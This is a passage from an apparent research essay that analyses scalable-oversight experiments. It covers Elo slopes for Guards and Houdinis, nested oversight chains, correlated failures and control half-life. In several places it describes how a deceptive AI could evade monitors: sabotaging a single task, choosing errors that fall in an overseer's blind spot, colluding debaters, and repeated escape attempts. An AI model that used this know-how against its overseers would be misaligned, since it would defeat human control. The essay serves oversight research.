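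Debate is a special case because the Houdini slope, m_H, is about zero. When m_H is zero, the gap drops out of the formula and the odds of successful oversight depend only on the judge's level. Stronger debaters widen the gap without changing the odds, while a weaker judge widens the gap and lowers the odds. A reader of the forum post by Engels and colleagues asked whether debate is then limited by how well the judge model resists deception. According to the fitted lines, it is, as long as the debaters' line stays flat.

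Citations of the work can easily miss this point. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception between unequal models in negotiations, notes that the results differ from game to game, but describes the framework mainly as showing how the degree of mismatch affects the chance that oversight fails. Anyone using the curves needs both models' ratings, unless the two slopes are equal.

### How well the data support the lines

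Each line is fitted to at most 15 points. Google made six of the models and Meta made five, so a trait shared by one company's models could tilt a line. The models' general ratings also cover a narrow range, which makes a slope hard to estimate. If the domain ratings scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 100 points, then with the 14 general ratings that Engels and colleagues list in their post, the margin of error on the slope would be about 0.75 either way. When the fitted slope is 1, the true slope could then easily be 0.3 or 1.7, and the difference between two slopes would be even less certain. Where the slopes differ as much as they do in Backdoor Code, the line that looks steeper probably is. I would be more careful with Mafia, where both lines rise.

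More games between the same models would not reduce the scatter much. In Wargames, each model played about 700 games in each role, enough to estimate the rating of an evenly matched player to within about 26 points. The scatter comes mostly from real differences between models with similar general ratings, and only a larger and more varied set of models would average it out. An easy test with the existing data would be to refit the curve without one developer's models at a time and see whether the slopes change.

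The general scale has its own errors because it depends on which answers Arena voters like. Random errors in the general ratings flatten the fitted lines. If the errors were half as large as the true spread between models, every slope would come out about 20% too low. Since both lines in a game use the same scale, this probably doesn't change which line is steeper, but it would make capability look less important for both sides.

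The Houdinis were also ordinary models that the experimenters had told to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train them as adversaries, but many were proprietary models that outsiders couldn't train that way. They accept that instructions alone may understate what an adversarial system could do. A low rating may also reflect reluctance rather than lack of skill. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames, so the team left it out of that game. Other models may have played without full effort, which a win rate wouldn't show. If more capable models had also had more safety training, their reluctance could flatten the Houdini line, making it a poor guide to a system trying its best to win.

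The narrator is another weakness of Wargames. One AI model invents the events and then decides who won, so the ratings partly measure what that model treats as plausible. Its habits were strong enough that the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, who appears to come from a chatbot role-playing site, turned up in 12% of the transcripts. To see whether stronger Houdinis would do better, the experimenters tried limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results hardly changed. They could also have tried a different narrator or had people judge a sample of the endings. Until someone does, I would give the Wargames slopes the least weight of the four. Even a perfect judge could only have judged which side wrote the better story, because describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

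The upper plateau is also missing from the evidence on oversight. Engels and colleagues assumed no saturation when they used the lines for forecasts, and they had little reason to expect it within the measured range. But points that are still rising give almost no information about where they will level off. Flat lines are ambiguous too, because a level stretch could be the bottom plateau, the top one or a game in which capability never matters. In an earlier version of the paper, some fitted slopes were slightly negative, and the team set them to zero as probable artefacts. That is sensible for a forecast, but it shows that the data barely constrain the exact value of a nearly flat slope.

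### A monitoring task with no visible slope

In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), by contrast, monitors did not clearly improve with capability. The study gave nine language models a monitoring task for which it could calculate the best possible accuracy. Where the right and wrong cases were perfectly distinguishable, the models fell short of that best score by 39.1 points on average, and their accuracy was close to chance. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points, and its rank correlation with capability was only 0.15. With nine models, according to the paper, the test could have detected only a large effect.

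Instructions made much more difference. The paper reports that a 20-line program could achieve the best possible score, so the task was not intrinsically hard. When the researchers gave seven of the models a procedure to follow, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which removed 61% of the shortfall from that score. They don't know what caused the remaining shortfall, and capability may still be part of it.

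The task was very different from the four games, so this result doesn't contradict the rising lines for Guards in three of them. But it does suggest that a Guard's rating depends on its instructions as well as on the model. Better instructions could raise the whole line, or flatten it by helping weak models more than strong ones. In Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments, for example, simpler instructions helped the weaker of two Qwen judges more than the stronger one. Someone fitting a curve should therefore repeat at least a few pairings with different instructions before attributing a Guard's failures to the capability gap.

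## When results improve as the supervised model gets stronger

Some results improve as the supervised model gets stronger, even though its lead over the overseer grows. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap on language tasks. In debates about stories the judges couldn't read, judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive models. Either result could mean that oversight works better than expected across wide gaps. It could also mean that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the overseer to catch, or that the model has no way to use its extra ability against the overseer in the experiment. The table lists five possible explanations, with a test for each.

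| Possible reason for the improvement | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model is right more often | Fix the share of wrong answers | The improvement shrinks or reverses |
| The overseer's helper became stronger too | Replace only the helper, then only the judge | A weaker helper removes the improvement, but a weaker judge hardly affects it |
| A stronger student copies fewer of its teacher's random errors | Give the teacher's errors a pattern | The improvement disappears |
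| The stronger model follows the rules better and argues more clearly | Assign it the wrong side | It also becomes more convincing when it is wrong |
| The game gives extra capability nothing to work with | Give the system a better strategy | Its win rate stays the same |

### Fewer mistakes to catch

An overseer's accuracy depends partly on how often the system is right. If *a* is the share of correct answers, then

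accuracy = *a* × acceptance rate + (1 − *a*) × detection rate.

Suppose a developer replaces a system that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and keeps the same overseer.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 92% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Overseer's accuracy | 78% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy if she accepted everything | 60% | 90% |
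| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 16 | 6 |

The overseer's accuracy rises from 78% with the weaker system to 86.8% with the stronger one, although she catches a smaller share of the stronger system's errors. Accepting every answer would be 60% accurate with the weaker system and 90% accurate with the stronger one, so she goes from 18 points above that baseline to 3.2 points below it. If only 60% of the stronger system's answers in the test were right, as with the weaker system, her accuracy would be 71.2%.

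Zhou and colleagues also measured how much checking raises accuracy, by comparing the answers an overseer accepts with all the answers. In the example, this gain falls from 17 points to 3. They found a similar pattern when GPT-4o checked real models' answers to 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. The gain was largest for weak and mid-strength answering models, and checking narrowed Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For strong models, checking added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

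*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, a protocol called OpenTrust in which the system chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so an OpenTrust judge would score very well while providing no oversight.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, where experimenters assigned sides at random, trusting the consultants made judges less accurate as the consultants got stronger.

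Whether fewer errors are worth a lower detection rate depends on the kind of error. If each error does little harm and the harms add up, as when a system sorts customer emails, letting through 6 errors instead of 16 is a clear improvement. But if the developer gives the better system more important work, the average error that gets through could become more than about 2.7 times as harmful, and the total harm would then be greater than before.

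When a single error causes failure, the improvement may hardly matter. Suppose a program has 50 parts and fails if any part contains an undetected error. If errors are independent, the chance of failure falls only from almost 100% to about 95%.

The trade is bad when the system chooses its errors. A system that does 999 tasks honestly and sabotages one needs only the sabotaged task to pass. In the example, the chance that it passes rises from 40% to 60%, and it would probably be higher still if the system chose a fault because it was hard to see.

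### A helper that improves with the system

In most debate experiments, both debaters are copies of one model. Upgrading that model keeps the debaters evenly matched but widens the capability gap between them and the judge. The judge may still do better, because the debater with the right answer is now better at exposing the other's mistakes.

Khan and colleagues gave each of 20 debaters two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The usual Elo formula then predicts how often the judge will pick the right answer. The ratings below are invented.

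| Defends the right answer (rating) | Defends the wrong answer (rating) | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (50) | Weak model (−50) | 64% |
| Strong model (300) | Strong model (100) | 76% |
| Weak model (50) | Strong model (100) | 43% |

The rise from 64% to 76% is a real gain in oversight, but it depends on the honest debater being as strong as the dishonest one. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case a stronger debater would not help the judge.

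Experimenters can measure how much of an improvement comes from the critic by bringing back the weaker critic while keeping the same judge and the stronger system's answers. If the improvement disappears, the developer will need a new, trustworthy critic for each new system.

Changing only the judge shows how much the judge's ability matters. Carro and colleagues came close to this test by using Claude Opus 4.5 for all their debates and varying the judges. Whether debate helped humans or GPT-5.2 more depends on the measure. It raised human accuracy by 16.3 points and GPT-5.2's by about 5.5. But GPT-5.2 had far fewer errors to correct, and debate reduced its error rate by about 37%, compared with 28% for humans.

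### Students that reject random errors

A student's accuracy on the examples its supervisor labelled has a similar decomposition. If the supervisor labels a share *s* of yes-or-no examples correctly, then

student's accuracy = *s* × share of right labels it agrees with + (1 − *s*) × share of wrong labels it rejects.

Suppose 70% of a supervisor's labels are right. A student that agrees with 90% of the right labels and rejects 40% of the wrong ones is 75% accurate. A stronger student that agrees with 95% and rejects 60% is 84.5% accurate. The trained system has improved, but the supervisor is no better at recognising errors. The gain came from the student finding her random errors harder to learn than the right answers.

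Experimenters can test whether this explains a trend by training both students on two more sets of labels, each 70% accurate. In one set the errors are random, and in the other they follow a simple rule, such as approving any answer that sounds confident. If the stronger student does better only on the first set, its advantage won't protect a developer from an overseer's consistent biases. Experimenters should also report the share of wrong labels each student rejects, because a stronger student could raise its overall accuracy just by agreeing with more of the right ones.

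Engels and colleagues suggest that their rating method could treat training on weak labels as another game, but they left this for later work.

### Better arguments and better rule-following

A more capable model may also do better because it follows the experiment's instructions more reliably. Khan and colleagues told the judges in their debates to trust only quotations that the software had verified. Stronger debaters used more of these quotations, chose longer ones, and invented quotations less often than weaker debaters did. In a separate test, an AI judge did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Part of the benefit of stronger debaters may therefore come from better use of the quotation tool, which would not help on a task with nothing to quote.

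A model's ability to follow instructions can also make it harder to oversee. The same team found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's job easy. A stronger model that sticks to its assigned side will make the judge less accurate under the same protocol. A model with more honesty training may concede more often and make the protocol look better than it is. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to one line of reasoning, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

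Researchers can check for these effects by having one model argue for the right answer and, separately, for the wrong one. Sudhir and colleagues measure how much more the judge believes the model when it argues for the right answer, and call this the *agent score difference*. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for it, and the wrong answer 0.6 when the model argues for that instead, one version of the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simpler version is the acceptance rate plus the detection rate minus 1. In the example of the two systems, this simpler score falls from 0.50 to 0.32 while the overseer's accuracy rises.

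They tried their measure in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, using GPT-4o mini as the judge and five versions of stronger models as debaters or consultants. In debate, more persuasive models had larger score differences, so persuasion favoured the truth. Consultancy showed no such trend. But the trend also appeared when the judge read a single one-sided argument, which did no better than having the judge answer without help. A protocol can therefore improve as models get stronger and still give no benefit at any level tested. They also calculated persuasiveness and the score difference from the same judge probabilities, so part of the trend may come from how the measures were calculated.

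### Games that leave no room for skill

A stronger Houdini may win no more often because the game offers no way to use the extra capability. This could explain the flat Houdini lines that Engels and colleagues found in debate and Wargames, though what prevents its use probably differs between the two games.

In debate, the same model argues for both answers, so its gains on the two sides can cancel out. It counts as a successful Houdini when the judge picks the wrong answer, but if an upgrade adds 100 points to its skill at defending each side, the judge's odds stay the same. Skill still matters when the debaters differ. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, the choice of underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating. They also found that the right side gains more from extra skill, which would predict a Houdini line that slopes downward. Engels and colleagues used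 only 20 questions from each dataset, so they could easily have missed a modest slope.

Wargames has no opposing debater to offset a Houdini's gains. An AI model scored the Houdinis on eight common strategies, and the pattern of scores was roughly similar across models. Engels and colleagues suggest that this similarity may be why stronger Houdinis didn't win more often. Either the stronger models didn't produce better plans, or the game's narrator wouldn't have rewarded better plans.

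To separate these two possibilities, a security specialist could write the Houdini's five actions for each month. If the win rate stayed the same, skill would not affect the game's outcome, and the flat line would be little evidence about real containment. If the specialist won far more often, the game would reward skill that current models don't show, and the line could turn upward with a future model. In debate, the equivalent test is to have a strong model defend the wrong answer against a weaker opponent.

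Results that stay flat as the supervised model gets stronger can also be reassuring. In Counting-to-21, for example, no opponent can beat a first player who knows the winning strategy. An oversight game with that property would be ideal, but similar scores from a dozen models aren't enough to show that a game has it. The developer would need a proof or a very thorough search for better strategies.

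### Testing two published improvements

Khan and colleagues reported that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Their result passes several of the tests:

- Every debate had one right and one wrong answer, so stronger debaters couldn't raise accuracy by being right more often.
- Each model argued both sides, and more persuasive models had a larger advantage when defending the right one. The team measured persuasiveness and judge accuracy on separate questions, which avoids building the trend into the measures.
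- The trend also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

The result is less secure on the other tests. The published accuracy trend comes from debates in which both sides improved together, so it doesn't apply to a strong liar facing a weaker honest debater. Better quotations may also explain much of the trend. The improvement is still valid as a finding about passing hidden evidence to the judge, but I would not extend it to gaps in reasoning, especially since later experiments found almost no such trend when the judge could see everything.

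Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic helped judges in the three most capable of the five pairings they tested. There is good evidence that the critic itself helped. Within each pairing, the same model answered the same problems with and without a critic, so a change in the share of wrong answers is unlikely to explain the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 had rejected too many right answers when it saw no arguments, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them, so the critic didn't just make judges more suspicious.

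The evidence does not support the apparent trend with capability, because the answering model, the critic and the judge all changed from one pairing to the next, and often the task did too. The experiment also didn't make any critic argue for the wrong side, so its results don't cover dishonest critics. A better test of the trend would keep one judge and one set of answers and use critics of several capability levels, then repeat the trials with answers from a stronger model.

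## Splitting the gap into a chain of overseers

A developer who needs to oversee a much more capable system may be able to cross the capability gap in steps. She can have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on until the chain reaches the target system. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*, or nested oversight for short, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan calls it bootstrapping.

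Some plans for automating safety research have the same structure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches one in which Agent 0 and human researchers gather evidence on whether Agent 1 is pursuing a hidden objective. If there is strong enough evidence that it is not, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2. The hope is that each gap stays small enough for Agent N to do the research needed to align Agent N+1.

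If the steps are independent and every one has to succeed, the chain's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 81%, and ten give 35%. Adding steps makes each gap smaller and each step easier, but it also adds chances to fail, so an extra step helps only if the first effect is larger.

### The success rate of a chain

Suppose each extra point of general Elo gives a model one extra point of domain Elo (skill at the oversight game), whether it plays Guard or Houdini. Let G be the final Houdini's lead over the first Guard in general Elo, and let D be its lead in domain Elo.

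A Houdini with the same general Elo as the first Guard would have G fewer domain points than the final Houdini, so it would lead that Guard by D − G points. This advantage at equal capability is negative when the game favours the Guard, and it stays the same along the chain because the two slopes are equal.

If the developer splits the gap into n equal steps, each Houdini is G/n points more capable than its Guard, which makes its lead D − G + G/n. Putting this lead into the Elo formula gives the Guard's chance at one step, and raising that to the power n gives the chance for the whole chain:

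p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]^n.

Adding steps shrinks G/n, which raises the probability inside the brackets, but it also raises the exponent n. The Houdini's lead never falls below D − G, however many steps the developer adds.

The table applies the formula to two invented games. At equal capability, the Guard leads by 200 points in the first game and 1,000 in the second.

| Steps | Each step (%), G = 500, D = 300 | Whole chain (%) | Each step (%), G = 1000, D = 0 | Whole chain (%) |
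|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 94.7 | 89.6 |
| 3 | 54.8 | 16.4 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 13.5 | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 10.7 | 99.0 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 66.2 | 8.4 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| 7 | 67.7 | 6.5 | 99.3 | 95.1 |

In the first game, a chain of two steps works best, though it still fails more than four times in five. Splitting the gap once cuts the Houdini's lead from 300 points to 50, but further splits improve each step too little to make up for the extra chances to fail.

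In the second game, six steps are best, but most of the improvement comes from the second step. Four steps do almost as well as six, so a developer could stop at four if intermediate models are expensive to build and test.

The second game has the wider capability gap but is much easier for the Guard. Engels and colleagues point out that, for a fixed D, a larger G makes oversight easier. With D at 300, raising G from 500 to 1,000 increases the best result from 18.4% to 76.2%. This is because a Houdini then needs more general capability to reach the same skill at the game, so the Houdinis partway along the chain are weaker opponents. The pattern doesn't mean that smarter systems are easier to oversee.

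### The best number of steps

When the game strongly favours the Guard, each step has a small chance of failure, roughly 10^((D − G + G/n)/400). The chance that the chain fails is then about n times as large. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero shows that this is smallest at

n = G ln(10) / 400,

or about one step for every 174 points of general Elo. For a gap of 1,000 points the formula gives 5.8, close to the best value of six in the table. Making the game still more favourable to the Guard raises the chain's success rate but hardly changes the best number of steps.

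Under the same assumptions, splitting the gap into two steps can't help unless the gap is more than about 241 points, however large the Guard's advantage. The models that Engels and colleagues tested span only 274 points, so a chain built from them would gain little at these slopes.

One step is also best when Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal capability, which means that D = G. Write x for 10^(G/400), the odds against the Guard in a single step. One step then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x), and two succeed with probability

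1 / (1 + √x)² = 1 / (1 + 2√x + x).

The second denominator is always larger, so two steps are always worse than one. With more steps, the expanded denominator still contains 1 and x plus other positive terms, so a single step is always best.

Engels and colleagues prove with calculus that one step is best when the game is evenly matched at equal capability, and their numerical results suggest the same whenever it favours the Houdini. When both slopes are 1, the second result also follows from expanding the denominator. A developer considering a chain should therefore first have each model play against a copy of itself. If the copy playing Houdini wins at least half the time, intermediate overseers probably won't help, and she needs a game that favours the Guard more.

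### Estimates for the four oversight games

Engels and colleagues applied the product rule to the lines they fitted for their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each game. At a gap of 400 points in general Elo, they estimated oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

Debate's estimate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% that a judge would score by guessing, so it is less of an exception than it looks. In a forum post, Engels and colleagues write that success in their games falls to about zero once the gap reaches roughly 1,000 points, but in their paper the curve for Debate levels off near 50%. The paper's version is more plausible for Debate, since guessing works equally well at any gap.

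If the debaters' line is exactly flat, a chain can't improve on a single debate. The first judge's odds of success are the same against any debaters, and each later step can only lower the overall odds of success.

Guessing also matters in Mafia, since villagers who vote at random win at least 38% of single games, far more than the estimated 13.5%. The Elo formula doesn't account for this minimum, so the estimate may be too pessimistic for villagers who know they are outmatched.

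In Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap. Guards gain more from general capability than Houdinis do in these games, so overseers have a larger advantage further along the chain.

Backdoor Code is different because the Houdini's line starts lower but rises more steeply. Engels and colleagues found that two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, while one step is best for smaller and larger gaps. A third invented game behaves the same way. In that game, the first Guard is 600 domain points ahead of an equally capable Houdini, and each general point adds 0.5 domain points for Guards and 1.5 for Houdinis.

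| Gap in general Elo | One step (%) | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| 600 | 15.1 | 20.9 | 19.6 |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With a gap of 200 points, a single step is already fairly reliable, so adding a second step creates more risk of failure than it removes. At 600 points, an intermediate model helps because it is a better Guard than the first model and still has an advantage over an equally capable Houdini. At 1,200 points, the intermediate model is 600 points more capable than the first Guard, which is where the two lines cross, so it no longer has that advantage. The second step then succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so the chain is less reliable than a single step.

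When the slopes differ, Engels and colleagues found numerically that one step becomes best roughly where D exceeds G times the average of the two slopes. The average slope in this invented game is 1, so the threshold is roughly where D reaches G, at a gap of 1,200 points.

A plateau in the Guard's or the Houdini's line would also change the best chain. If the first Guard already plays as well as any model can, stronger Guards add nothing, so one step is best. If the Houdini's line levels off, the last step can span the whole plateau, because the strongest Houdini on it is no harder to beat than the weakest.

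### Training through intermediate models

A few researchers have run real chains, but their overseers labelled examples to train the next model instead of trying to contain an adversary. A bad step in such a chain makes the next overseer worse but doesn't necessarily ruin the whole chain, so the product rule doesn't apply directly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the idea on chess puzzles, where a single step had worked poorly across wide gaps. The smallest model labelled puzzles to train a larger model, which labelled puzzles for a still larger one, which then trained the largest. Adding these two intermediate models increased PGR (the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers), especially for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising as the gap widened instead of levelling off.

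In preliminary experiments, the same method produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues expected this, because PGR in those tasks had not fallen as the gap widened, so smaller gaps would help less. They concluded that simple bootstrapping can help in some settings but will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

A longer chain did better by discarding doubtful labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) started with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and worked up to a 14-billion-parameter one, again on chess puzzles. At each step, a small network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate whether the teacher's proposed move was right. The student trained only on the moves rated most likely to be right. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on the same number of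 the teacher's moves, picked at random.

| Puzzles solved (%) | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of labels, one step from 0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random sample of labels, chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels, one step from 0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered labels, chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Same number of correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

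Without the filter, the chain improved the largest student by only 1 point over a single step, compared with 4.1 points with the filter. A better single teacher could have provided about half of the 4.1-point gain, since one filtered step from the 8-billion-parameter model reached 46.1%.

The filter matters so much because the first teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the moves the filter kept were correct. The largest student outperformed one trained on correct labels, so training on correct labels didn't set an upper limit on performance. Most of that advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the teacher's answers with correct ones on the puzzles the filter had chosen for the one-step student, that student solved 43.6%, about the same as with the teacher's answers.

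The filter also limits what we can learn about oversight from the experiment, because it was trained on puzzles with known answers. The researchers chose chess partly because there are enough such puzzles to train a filter and a student several times over. A filter can transfer to a different dataset with the same kind of questions and answers, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it worked less well when the task's format changed. The chain also dealt only with honest errors, and a deceptive teacher might learn to make its wrong answers look trustworthy.

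*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) similarly promotes each student to teacher. For the next round, it selects pairs of videos on which the student and its weaker teachers disagree, such as pairs that only the student can tell apart. A safety developer could use such disagreements to decide where to use scarce expert labels.

### When the steps are not independent

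The product rule is exact if each step's probability is its chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. But Engels and colleagues measured each step separately, using Guards that had not been overseen in an earlier step. They warn that dependence between steps in a real chain could make errors compound or cancel out.

Shared blind spots between steps don't necessarily lower a chain's success rate. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds 81% of the time. If one shared weakness causes every failure, the steps always fail together and the chain succeeds 90% of the time. The chain's success rate is lowest, at 80%, when the two steps never fail together.

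More generally, a chain's failure rate can't exceed the sum of its steps' failure rates, however the failures depend on one another. The best chain in the second invented game would therefore succeed at least 95.1% of the time, compared with 95.2% under the product rule. This guarantee is much weaker when the steps are unreliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that it falls to zero once the average reliability of the n steps is below 1 − 1/n, which is 83% for six steps.

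Blind spots do more damage when a developer relies on several checks within one step, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of AI agents, one handing its work to the other, on 18,000 tasks that a program could score. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Their failures overlapped less when the second agent used a different model. Choosing that model from a different company made no further difference.

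In an extreme case simulated in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a panel of three reviewers decided by majority whether to stop unsafe tasks. The panel failed on 0.4% of the tasks under normal conditions and on 99.6% when the same fault corrupted what all the reviewers could observe. A developer who had tested the panel only under normal conditions would have greatly overestimated the reliability of that step.

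Correlated errors can also affect the evidence for the whole chain. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI research agents may share weights, training data and methods, which makes errors in their findings correlated. If every safety test along the chain misses the same kind of sabotage, every measured success rate will be too high, and multiplying the rates will not reveal the mistake.

### Faults that pass down the chain

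A compromised overseer can approve a compromised successor or sabotage the research meant to expose it, so the developer can't rely on later steps to correct an earlier failure. This doesn't by itself make the estimate too high, because the product rule already counts the whole chain as failed if any step fails.

The estimate is too high if a step can appear to succeed while leaving a smaller fault behind. Suppose that each model in the second invented game passes its test but is 50 domain points worse as a Guard than we would expect from the model before it, and that these losses accumulate. The success rate of the six-step chain then falls from 95.2% to 89.3%. Even this modest loss at each handover makes a shorter chain better. The best chain now has four steps and succeeds 91.8% of the time.

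Experiments on models that train on their own output show that faults can build up gradually. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model to imitate its own answers to prompts that also contained a harmless cue, using each trained version as the teacher for the next round. The models initially refused harmful requests but became steadily more willing to answer them. There was no capability gap between teacher and student, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly faults would grow in nested oversight. But it gives developers a reason to compare each new model with the first one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

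Later correction can make a chain more reliable. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so a chain can remove some faults. A developer could also use each new model to re-examine the older ones. If six independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73.5% of the time. If later checks repair half of the failures at each step before they do any harm, that rises to 85.9%.

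Errors may be hard to catch in time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most sciences can correct their mistakes through repeated tests, but that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. The re-examination also has to be independent of the faulty model, because a successor that learned from that model's judgements may have inherited the fault it is supposed to find.

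### Repeated attempts

A success rate for one contest doesn't cover a system that gets many chances to defeat oversight. If each of N copies makes one attempt, with a chance F of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − F)^N.

In the best six-step chain of the second invented game, F is about 0.8% at each step. With 100 independent attempts, the Houdini would have a 56% chance of at least one success at any one step. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that copies can succeed or fail together because they share a model, a task or an environment. The chance then lies between F and the smaller of NF and 1, where N is the number of attempts. Here, that range is 0.8% to 82%.

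This calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't stop the others. If the copies act one after another, and the Guard notices the first failed attempt and shuts them all down, the Houdini's chance of success stays at 0.8%. For a long chain, stopping everything after one detected attempt could help more than a somewhat better Guard. This rule depends on the Guard noticing failed attempts, which in Backdoor Code would include attempts that never produced a working fault.

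### What a reliable chain would require

For a six-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/6), or about 99.83%, if the steps are equally reliable and independent. The Guard therefore needs odds of almost 600 to 1 at every step, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,110 domain points.

The Guard needs this lead over a Houdini that is more capable than itself. In the game with a general gap of 1,000 points, each step gives the Houdini about 167 extra points, so the Guard's advantage at equal capability would have to be nearly 1,280 points. Guards would have to almost never lose to equally capable Houdinis, rather than just usually win. A developer is more likely to reach that advantage by changing the game, for example by giving the Guard better tools or the Houdini fewer opportunities, than by adding steps.

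Even a 99% chain may not be safe enough if the developer has to repeat it for each new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues assume that one failure means a permanent loss of control. If a chain fails with probability p and the developer runs one every τ years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

t½ = τ ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

They call this the *control half-life*. With one chain a year, the half-life is about 14 years if each chain succeeds 95.2% of the time and about 69 years if each succeeds 99% of the time. Running a chain every three months would cut those figures to about 3.5 and 17 years.

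## How far the measured curves can be extended

A curve fitted at small capability gaps can be extended to larger ones only if the same factors still apply there. Even the success rates that Engels and colleagues give for their four oversight games at a gap of 400 points are extrapolations, because their models span only 274 points.

A proof can justify extending a curve beyond the measured capability gaps. Multiplying proposed factors, for instance, verifies them equally well at any gap. Without a proof, a developer needs evidence about why the curve has its shape. Suppose detection falls because stronger models make fewer careless slips, as Zhou and colleagues believe. The developer could test this now by editing the slips out of a weaker model's wrong answers and measuring detection again. If detection is then as low as it is for a much stronger model, the decline may level off once the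 slips are gone.

### Errors that a system chooses

Extending the curves from honest mistakes to deliberate ones is a larger step than extending them to a wider capability gap. Suppose a system's honest mistakes fall into 20 equally common kinds. The overseer catches every mistake of 19 kinds and none of the twentieth, so her detection rate is 95%. A system that uses information about this blind spot to evade detection will make only the twentieth kind of mistake, and her detection rate will fall to zero.

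An overseer that detects 99% of honest mistakes could still miss every mistake of one kind, if that kind makes up 1% of the total. Its detection rate is also no evidence about how well it detects faults that honest systems never produce, such as code that misbehaves only after a certain date.

How much worse she does depends on how well the system can predict her verdicts. If it picks one of the 20 kinds at random, she still catches 95%. A more capable system can probably predict her verdicts better, so her reliability against it is likely to move from the average towards the worst case. A developer can look for that worst case by paying people, or training models, to defeat the overseer. Her true worst case is at least as bad as the lowest detection rate found this way, and a more capable attacker might find something worse.

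### Training against the overseer

A system can also find an overseer's blind spots without intending to, if training rewards whatever the overseer approves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other, mostly smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against an imitation, its score from the imitation kept rising, while its score from the stand-in rose and then fell. This effect was weaker with larger imitations. A larger language model did not exploit the imitations noticeably more than a smaller one. That is mildly reassuring, but both language models were small by current standards.

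An invented example shows how this can happen even though the overseer's skill never changes. At first, 60% of a system's answers are right, 38% are obviously wrong and 2% are subtly wrong. The questions are hard, so the overseer accepts only 80% of the right answers. She also accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. In each round of training, each type of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often she accepts it.

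| Rounds of training | Answers she accepts (%) | Answers that are right (%) | Wrong answers she detects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 60 | 86 |
| 3 | 80 | 95 | 12 |
| 10 | 81 | 90 | 10 |
| 20 | 83 | 74 | 10 |
| 29 | 85 | 50 | 10 |

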